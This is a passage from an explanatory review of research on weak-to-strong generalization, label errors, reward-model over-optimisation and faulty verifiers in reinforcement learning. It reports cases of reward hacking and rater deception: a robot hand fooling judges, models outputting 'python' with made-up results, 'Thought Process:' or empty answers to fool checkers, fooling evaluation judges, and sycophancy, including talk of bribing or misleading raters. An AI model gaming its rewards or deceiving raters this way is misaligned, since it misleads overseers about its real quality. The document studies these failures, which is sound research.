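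Since 2024, theorists have tried to explain how a student can beat a supervisor whose labels it learns from. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) relates the student's gain to its disagreement with the supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the general form of such results:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − ( misfit − ε )

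The *misfit* is the remaining difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels, and ε is a correction term. For squared error, the result is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose training selects, from the functions available to the student, the one closest to the supervisor's predictions. If the true function is also available, and so is every average of two available functions, then the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. The student's squared distance from the truth is therefore smaller than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, and ε is zero. If the supervisor's squared error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's squared error is at most 0.20.

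In these theories, the student improves because it cannot reproduce some of the supervisor's errors. A student able to fit every label would have no misfit and no guaranteed gain, so extra capacity should be a disadvantage. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* criticizes such analyses for not explaining why a larger student is usually necessary. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) adds that much of this work does not guarantee the same gains under gradient descent.

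Pretraining could resolve the puzzle, because it changes which functions are easy for a model to learn. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), whether a student copies an error depends on the main directions in which its internal features vary. The student does not repeat errors outside those directions on new inputs, however closely it fits the training labels. This resembles the earlier example of benign overfitting, where a learner spread the noise across a million weak directions, so it had little effect on predictions. But an error that lines up with a strong feature can carry over to new inputs. For example, if a model has a clear internal feature for text length, it can easily copy a supervisor's habit of misjudging long texts.

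*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) gives a related result for networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so that their width alone determines their strength. If the supervisor's function is split into components of increasing complexity, the student copies those up to the complexity of the true function, while its more complex components stay close to their starting values. On this account, a larger student would remove errors more complex than the true function but keep the simpler ones, which is close to what item 20 requires.

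These results still depend on special conditions. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier explanations by whether they assume that the student has more capacity, has a stronger penalty on complexity, or stops training early. It examines students with none of these advantages, beginning with linear regression in which the supervisor and the student can represent the same functions.

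If a student copies only some of its supervisor's errors, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that when a student filters its labels in a fixed way, the choice among several weak supervisors depends only on the part of their errors that gets through the filter. Weighting the supervisors by their raw errors can give a result many times worse than the best available. Suppose one supervisor is wrong on 20 per cent of items and the student removes three quarters of those errors, while another is wrong on 10 per cent and the student removes none. The student is left with 5 per cent error from the first supervisor and 10 per cent from the second.

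### Tests with open models

Other researchers have repeated the basic experiment with models that anyone can download. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports tests on 12 pairs of models and 15 of the original language tasks, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. It examines how a student that starts at 60 per cent accuracy can reach 75 per cent by learning from a supervisor that is right only 70 per cent of the time. This is possible if each model has knowledge that the other lacks. *Accuracy Is Not Value* cites these experiments as evidence that the gain depends on how well the two models complement each other as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

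*Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that larger students agreed less with their supervisor, but under ordinary training agreement fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. It fell from 0.88 to 0.75 when the researchers passed the labels through a chain of increasingly large models. These figures include items that the supervisor got right, so lower agreement is not always an improvement.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports experiments in which students with 160 million to 1 billion parameters were trained on labels from a supervisor with 70 million. The students' accuracy approached the supervisor's. The paper attributes this to overfitting the weak labels, which can leave a student only as accurate as its supervisor or even less accurate. These students were far smaller than GPT-4, so they may have had less knowledge of their own to counteract errors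 in the labels.

### Flipped labels in a prompt

Language models can also learn from labelled examples in a prompt, without any change to their parameters, so researchers can easily present a very short error rule. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per class and asked them to classify a new item. They flipped an increasing share of the example labels, until every positive film review was labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples would score below 50 per cent.

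In this experiment, the larger, more capable models copied a simple error more readily than the small ones, which mostly ignored the flipped labels and lost only a little accuracy. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent with correct examples to 22.5 per cent with every label flipped. It would have scored 9.7 per cent if it had reversed all its answers.

Size was not the only factor. The largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, fell to roughly chance but not below it. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found that much smaller models of a later generation could follow flipped labels. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, on prompts with twelve examples. For each prompt they measured a *margin*, the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the model made the label that the examples called for than the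 other label. They then separated the influence of the examples (R) from that of the words' ordinary meanings (P):

R = ( margin with normal labels + margin with flipped labels ) / 2

P = ( margin with normal labels − margin with flipped labels ) / 2

| Parameters | Influence of the examples (R) | Influence of word meaning (P) | Margin with flipped labels (R − P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
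| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

The smallest model assigned the two labels about equal probability, while the largest made the flipped label almost three times as probable as the ordinary one. Both influences grew with model size, but the influence of the examples grew faster. Gao and Gao traced the change to *attention heads*, components that move information between positions in the text. Some heads copied labels from similar examples, and others suppressed the answer suggested by a word's meaning. Their combined effect increased with model size.

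Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer a theory of a related effect, the greater sensitivity of larger models to random noise in a prompt. In their simplest case, a small transformer predicts numbers from examples whose inputs vary along several directions, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on. A model of size r uses only the r directions with the largest variances. If it trained on prompts of N examples, the best weight for each of these is

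weight on direction i = N / ( (N + 1) × λ_i + sum of all the λ )

and the other directions get a weight of zero. With M examples in a new prompt and label noise of variance σ², each direction in use adds up to about σ²/M to the squared error. A model that uses a hundred directions can therefore pick up ten times as much noise as one that uses ten, although it also picks up patterns that the smaller model misses. Experiments by Shi and colleagues with Llama models on five language tasks agreed with the theory. It explains why a larger model might be more easily distracted, but random noise has no rule, so it is not evidence about the copying of habits.

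Reports on small models conflict. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that they cannot learn flipped labels, partly because no answer matched both the true label and the flipped one. That result doesn't support the claim, since no answer can match both in a two-class task with every label flipped. Better evidence is that the models' answers matched the flipped labels 51.6 per cent of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6 per cent on another, which is close to chance. By contrast, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models tested, including two with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks such as recognising hate speech. Those two models had a different design from ordinary transformers, so size may matter less than the comparison within one family suggests.

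Training a model to follow instructions can also change the result. Jerry Wei and colleagues found that when every label in the prompt was flipped, the accuracy of Google's original PaLM models fell below chance, to as low as 31 per cent, while that of the instruction-tuned versions did not. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels partly restored the ability to follow flipped labels. But in Gao and Gao's test of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, instruction tuning multiplied both influences by about 2.5 and left their ratio unchanged. Whether a model loses this ability may therefore depend on the kind of tuning.

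A model that follows a prompt with every label flipped is not clearly making a mistake, since the user may want the labels reversed. Burns and colleagues made a closer comparison by prompting students with a few examples labelled by a weak supervisor, including its ordinary mistakes. Weak labels gave worse results than true ones, but the largest students prompted this way did at least as well as students fine-tuned on weak labels. Larger models were thus better at following a flipped rule that takes one sentence to state, and they also got better results from labels whose mistakes followed no such simple rule.

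## What label errors imply for systems optimised against human ratings

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Simplicia asks why biased ratings should do more than slightly reduce an AI system's performance, since networks trained on very noisy digits still read new digits well. Her suggestion depends on four claims:

1. Networks trained on flawed labels still get most new inputs right.
2. The errors in human ratings resemble the errors in those labels.
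3. If a model of human ratings is right about most outputs, a system optimised for high ratings will produce mostly good outputs.
4. A small drop in average quality does little harm.

Experiments with classifiers have had mixed results on whether networks tolerate flawed labels, because networks often repeat systematic labelling errors. These experiments cannot test the claim about systems optimised against human ratings. A classifier doesn't influence which pictures it receives, and its test error is an average over typical pictures. A chatbot trained on ratings writes its own outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more common, including any that don't deserve their high ratings.

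Commenters on Davis's dialogue also doubted that a small drop in quality would be harmless. One wrote that 90 per cent accuracy would be far too low for a powerful system that people use a vast number of times. If each action had an independent 1 per cent chance of a disastrous mistake, a hundred actions would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one disaster. Another commenter replied that a system able to reflect on its decisions would notice when one was out of character, so its mistakes would not be independent. On that view, the errors that matter are those in the goals the system settles on.

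### A reward model that is right 99 per cent of the time

People can't rate every output during training, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, train a *reward model* to predict them, and optimise the chatbot against the reward model's scores. The simplest method is *best-of-n*, in which the chatbot writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score.

Suppose the true quality of a chatbot's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the reward model scores 99 per cent of them exactly right. The other 1 per cent contain an invented citation. These answers are worth only 2, but the reward model gives them 12, because citations impressed the human raters and nobody checked them. The best-scoring answer is then a mistake whenever at least one of the n answers contains such a citation:

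chance of choosing a mistake = 1 − 0.99^n

average true quality = 0.99^n × 10n/(n + 1) + (1 − 0.99^n) × 2

The term 10n/(n + 1) is the average quality of the best of n correctly scored answers.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Chance of choosing a mistake | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.4 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 63% | 11.2 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 12.0 | 2.0 |

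The reward model is equally accurate on typical answers in every row. A little optimisation improves the chatbot a lot, but using the reward model to choose from a thousand answers gives a worse result than picking one at random.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. If the reward model had given the same 1 per cent of answers a score of 0, best-of-1,000 would still find an almost perfect answer. Whether the errors follow a pattern also matters. If the undeserved 12s fell on answers at random, best-of-1,000 would in effect pick an answer at random, with an average quality of 5. Training the chatbot itself against the reward model could teach it to invent citations, but not to write answers that were overrated at random, since those would have nothing in common.

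### Over-optimisation from 2017 to 2022

In a well-known early case from 2017, Dario Amodei and colleagues showed people examples of a robot's behaviour, fitted a function to their choices, and trained the robot to score well on it. The robot was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to hold its hand between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people judging it.

In the comments, Wentworth's Doomimir cited this as proof that systems already learn to exploit rating errors. Davis, writing as Simplicia, answered that the robot had learned everything from ratings, starting from nothing. A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, and developers can penalise it for moving far from where it started. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early use of this penalty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to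 summarize from human feedback*, used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts:

reward = score − β × log( probability of the summary now / probability before optimisation )

The average of the logarithm is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the model has moved, and β sets how strong the penalty is. Optimisation helped at first. People preferred the summaries of an optimised model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

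Davis pointed out that when Stiennon and colleagues weakened the penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell. Some of the over-optimised summaries contained triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall without paying for new human ratings. They let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans, used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against the small models and tracked its gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as constants that depend on the reward model, the gains were

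best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

Under best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at distance d = a/2b and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data both raised the gold scores.

Ordinary random noise would not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then

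true quality gained per point of score = Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(noise) )

If quality and rating error have equal variances, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, so optimisation should never lower quality. The gold score did fall, so the errors either had a different distribution or depended on the answers. The errors from invented citations differ in both ways, because they are rare, large and tied to a particular kind of answer.

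The labels in this experiment contained no errors by the gold model's standard, because the gold model always preferred the answer it scored higher. The small reward models went wrong because they had learned the gold model imperfectly. The experiment therefore shows the danger of optimising against a flawed reward model, but not that labelling errors caused the flaws. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a similar experiment that adds noise to the preferences. One type of formula fitted the results well across model sizes, noise levels and methods of optimisation.

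### Staying close to the pretrained model

The penalty is the optimists' most concrete reply, and the citation example shows how it works. The most rewarding behaviour under a penalty of strength β is to produce each answer with a frequency proportional to

original probability × e^(score/β)

| Strength of penalty (β) | Share of answers with invented citations | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
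| 5 | 3% | 6.4 |
| 2 | 12% | 7.3 |
| 1 | 43% | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 2.6 |

A well-chosen penalty keeps most of the benefit and avoids most of the harm, and stopping early does much the same. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping sooner. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

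The penalty discourages rare behaviour more than common behaviour, but by less than one might expect. If a pretrained model does something with probability p, training it to do so every time requires a KL divergence of at least log(1/p). This minimum is 4.6 for a behaviour with a probability of 1 per cent and 20.7 for one with a probability of one in a billion. The second behaviour is ten million times rarer, but its minimum divergence is only 4.5 times as large. A commenter in the thread adds that threats and promises are not especially rare in web text, so staying close to that text does not rule them out.

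These results are compatible with Turner's narrower claim that labelling mistakes will do some harm but are not obviously lethal. Gao and colleagues also found that a chatbot with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion. Both reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence. Davis cited this against rumours that larger models exploit their raters more, though comparing two sizes of an old model gives only weak evidence of a trend.

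Choosing β or a stopping point also requires some measure of true quality. In the citation example, the average score keeps rising as the penalty weakens, so a developer who looked only at the scores would never see a reason to stop.

### Errors that raters and evaluators share

Developers usually measure true quality by asking more people. Wentworth objected that this cannot reveal the errors that worry him most. Stiennon and colleagues could see quality fall because "pls halp" got high scores from the reward model but not from people. If people had liked it too, the same chart would have shown steady improvement.

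He gave several examples of errors that could go unnoticed. Raters may reward a widely believed falsehood even though the model was trained on the papers that refute it. They may lack the time to check citations. They also score advice before anyone can see its long-term effects, such as those of leaded petrol. In the citation example, evaluators who were as impressed as the raters would mistake the average score for the true quality and report a rise from 5 to 12, while the true quality fell to 2.

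Careful supervision of raters reduces some errors. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered their questions in a chat room, and checked their work. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77 per cent of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73 per cent. In an earlier project, labellers had approved summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. The researchers could see this problem because they judged the summaries differently, but high agreement does not rule out mistakes that both groups make.

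Wentworth proposes evaluating systems against a standard better than the labels used to train them. He praised OpenAI's experiments with weak supervisors for doing this. Researchers can also do it in mathematics and programming, where they can corrupt the reward during training and still check the final answers exactly.

### Random and systematic errors in rewards

Many developers now train language models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several answers to a problem, a checker marks each one 1 or 0, and training makes the answers with above-average marks more probable. The size of each adjustment depends on the answer's *advantage*:

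advantage = ( reward − average reward of the group ) / standard deviation of the group

A checker can wrongly accept a bad answer (a false positive) or wrongly reject a good one (a false negative). If it accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 20 per cent of right ones, both at random, then a right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The difference of 0.7 still favours right answers, though less strongly than a perfect checker would. In general it is

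J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

and learning should continue as long as J is above zero. Random errors in the digit labels weakened the training signal in much the same way.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this with a model of 8 billion parameters that learned to write short Python programs. They reversed every test result in a random share of the groups, so that failures counted as passes and passes as failures. With no results reversed, the model scored 0.890 out of 1 on new problems. Reversing up to 20 per cent of the groups lowered the score by about one percentage point, and reversing 30 per cent lowered it by about two, although the uncertainty allows for larger losses. The score dropped substantially at 40 per cent.

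When another language model judged the programs instead, the best score was 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters but only 0.704 with one of 4 billion, compared with 0.900 for clean training. These were single runs, and the judges differed in both how often they erred and what they got wrong. Plesner and colleagues say that their random errors do not represent a checker that consistently misjudges certain kinds of program.

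Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such blind spots on purpose. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimals. With a correct checker, the share of right answers rose from about 20 to about 90 per cent. They then gave the checker various faults:

| Fault in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy in most cases |
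| Rejects right answers that contain a common formatting mark | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower learning, then improvement |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

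The models learned to avoid the checker errors that lowered their scores. When the checker rejected English, one model began answering in Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Errors that gave wrong answers high scores were worse. When the checker accepted near misses, within about 50 steps nearly all the models' wrong answers were close enough to the right number to pass, so almost every answer got a 1. Once every answer in a group gets a 1, every advantage is zero, and the model has nothing more to learn from.

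"Certainly" and "python" are equally short rules, but their effects were very different. Models that opened with "Certainly" mostly went on to do the sum properly. Models rewarded for "python" wrote a piece of code and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a *conditional advantage*:

conditional advantage of a trigger = average true advantage of the answers that contain it

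The true advantage is the advantage a correct checker would give. In tests with many three-word or similar triggers, accuracy tended to collapse when a common trigger had a negative conditional advantage and to level off when a common trigger had a positive one. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage usually faded before the model learned to exploit them. This supports Simplicia's view that reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that has already earned rewards and does not search every possible way to earn more.

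The overall error rate did not predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues tested checkers that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right number, either on both sides or on one side only. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start of training but led to lower accuracy, apparently because the models learned to aim consistently too high or too low. A figure such as "99 per cent accurate" would therefore be a poor guide to whether a reward is safe to optimise, as would the length of the error rule, which is central to the bit-counting argument for item 20.

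Using a correct checker at every tenth step restored most of the progress where accuracy had levelled off. Where accuracy had collapsed, the models needed the correct checker at every second step, and in most cases they still produced the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

### Judges that a model can fool

Egashira and colleagues chose their triggers by hand, but some of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi review in *Checking the Checkers* (2026) used real checkers and judges. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may stop or reverse it. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, the language model acting as judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning. After training, 94 per cent of the outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another test, training collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because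 the model had learned to submit empty answers.

Models do not learn to exploit every weakness in the tests or judges that score them. Programming tests that accepted some faulty programs raised rewards during training but did not lower accuracy on other problems. When researchers gave judges eight artificial biases, models trained against those judges learned to exploit six, after 68 to 478 training steps, but not the other two.

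Some systematic errors cannot be exploited. Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers in the answer key with a model's typical mistakes. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. The model had no control over which problems had wrong answers in the key, so there was no general trick to learn. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a labeller who misreads slanted 1s, and accuracy fell gradually, as Simplicia expected.

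The evidence that models tolerate random errors also has limits. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, and one model still reached 72 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 per cent after clean training. A different model collapsed when 30 per cent were reversed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points on the same test from completely random rewards, which contain no information about the right answers. The test questions may have been in its training data, since it could complete more than half of them from their opening words. In the review, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

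Better judges helped in some cases, but not when the criteria themselves were wrong. In medical tasks where a judge marked answers against a list of criteria, a weak judge increasingly gave credit for criteria the answers did not meet, while a strong judge showed no such trend. But judges working without the list still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78 per cent of the prompts, so the trained model had improved only by the list's standard. Another experiment produced the failure Wentworth described, with language models in place of people. A model trained with a more capable judge learned to write answers that also fooled the separate judge used for evaluation, and it won 90 per cent of its comparisons in a creative-writing test.

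### Pleasing the rater

Human raters would notice an empty answer, so the errors a chatbot can exploit in people are likely to be subtler. Simplicia expected some *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear, but found this much less frightening than a chatbot that threatens or bribes its raters. GPT-4 could suggest bribery when Davis asked it how to get better ratings, but Simplicia saw no sign that it attempted any. Wentworth's Doomimir replied that threats and empty promises are poor ways to get high ratings, because raters know that the chatbot can't carry them out, and that misleading raters works better and is harder to notice.

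If the arithmetic experiments carry over to conversation, they suggest how sycophancy might develop. Agreeing with the user is common in human writing, so a pretrained model will do it often from the start. If users are right more often than not, agreement also has a positive conditional advantage. In the experiments, triggers of this kind made accuracy level off without collapsing. Similarly, a chatbot rewarded for agreement would keep some of its accuracy, but training would do little to improve it where its users are wrong. But on subjects where most users hold a false belief, the conditional advantage of agreeing is negative, and training could make the chatbot less accurate while evaluators who share the belief record the change as progress.
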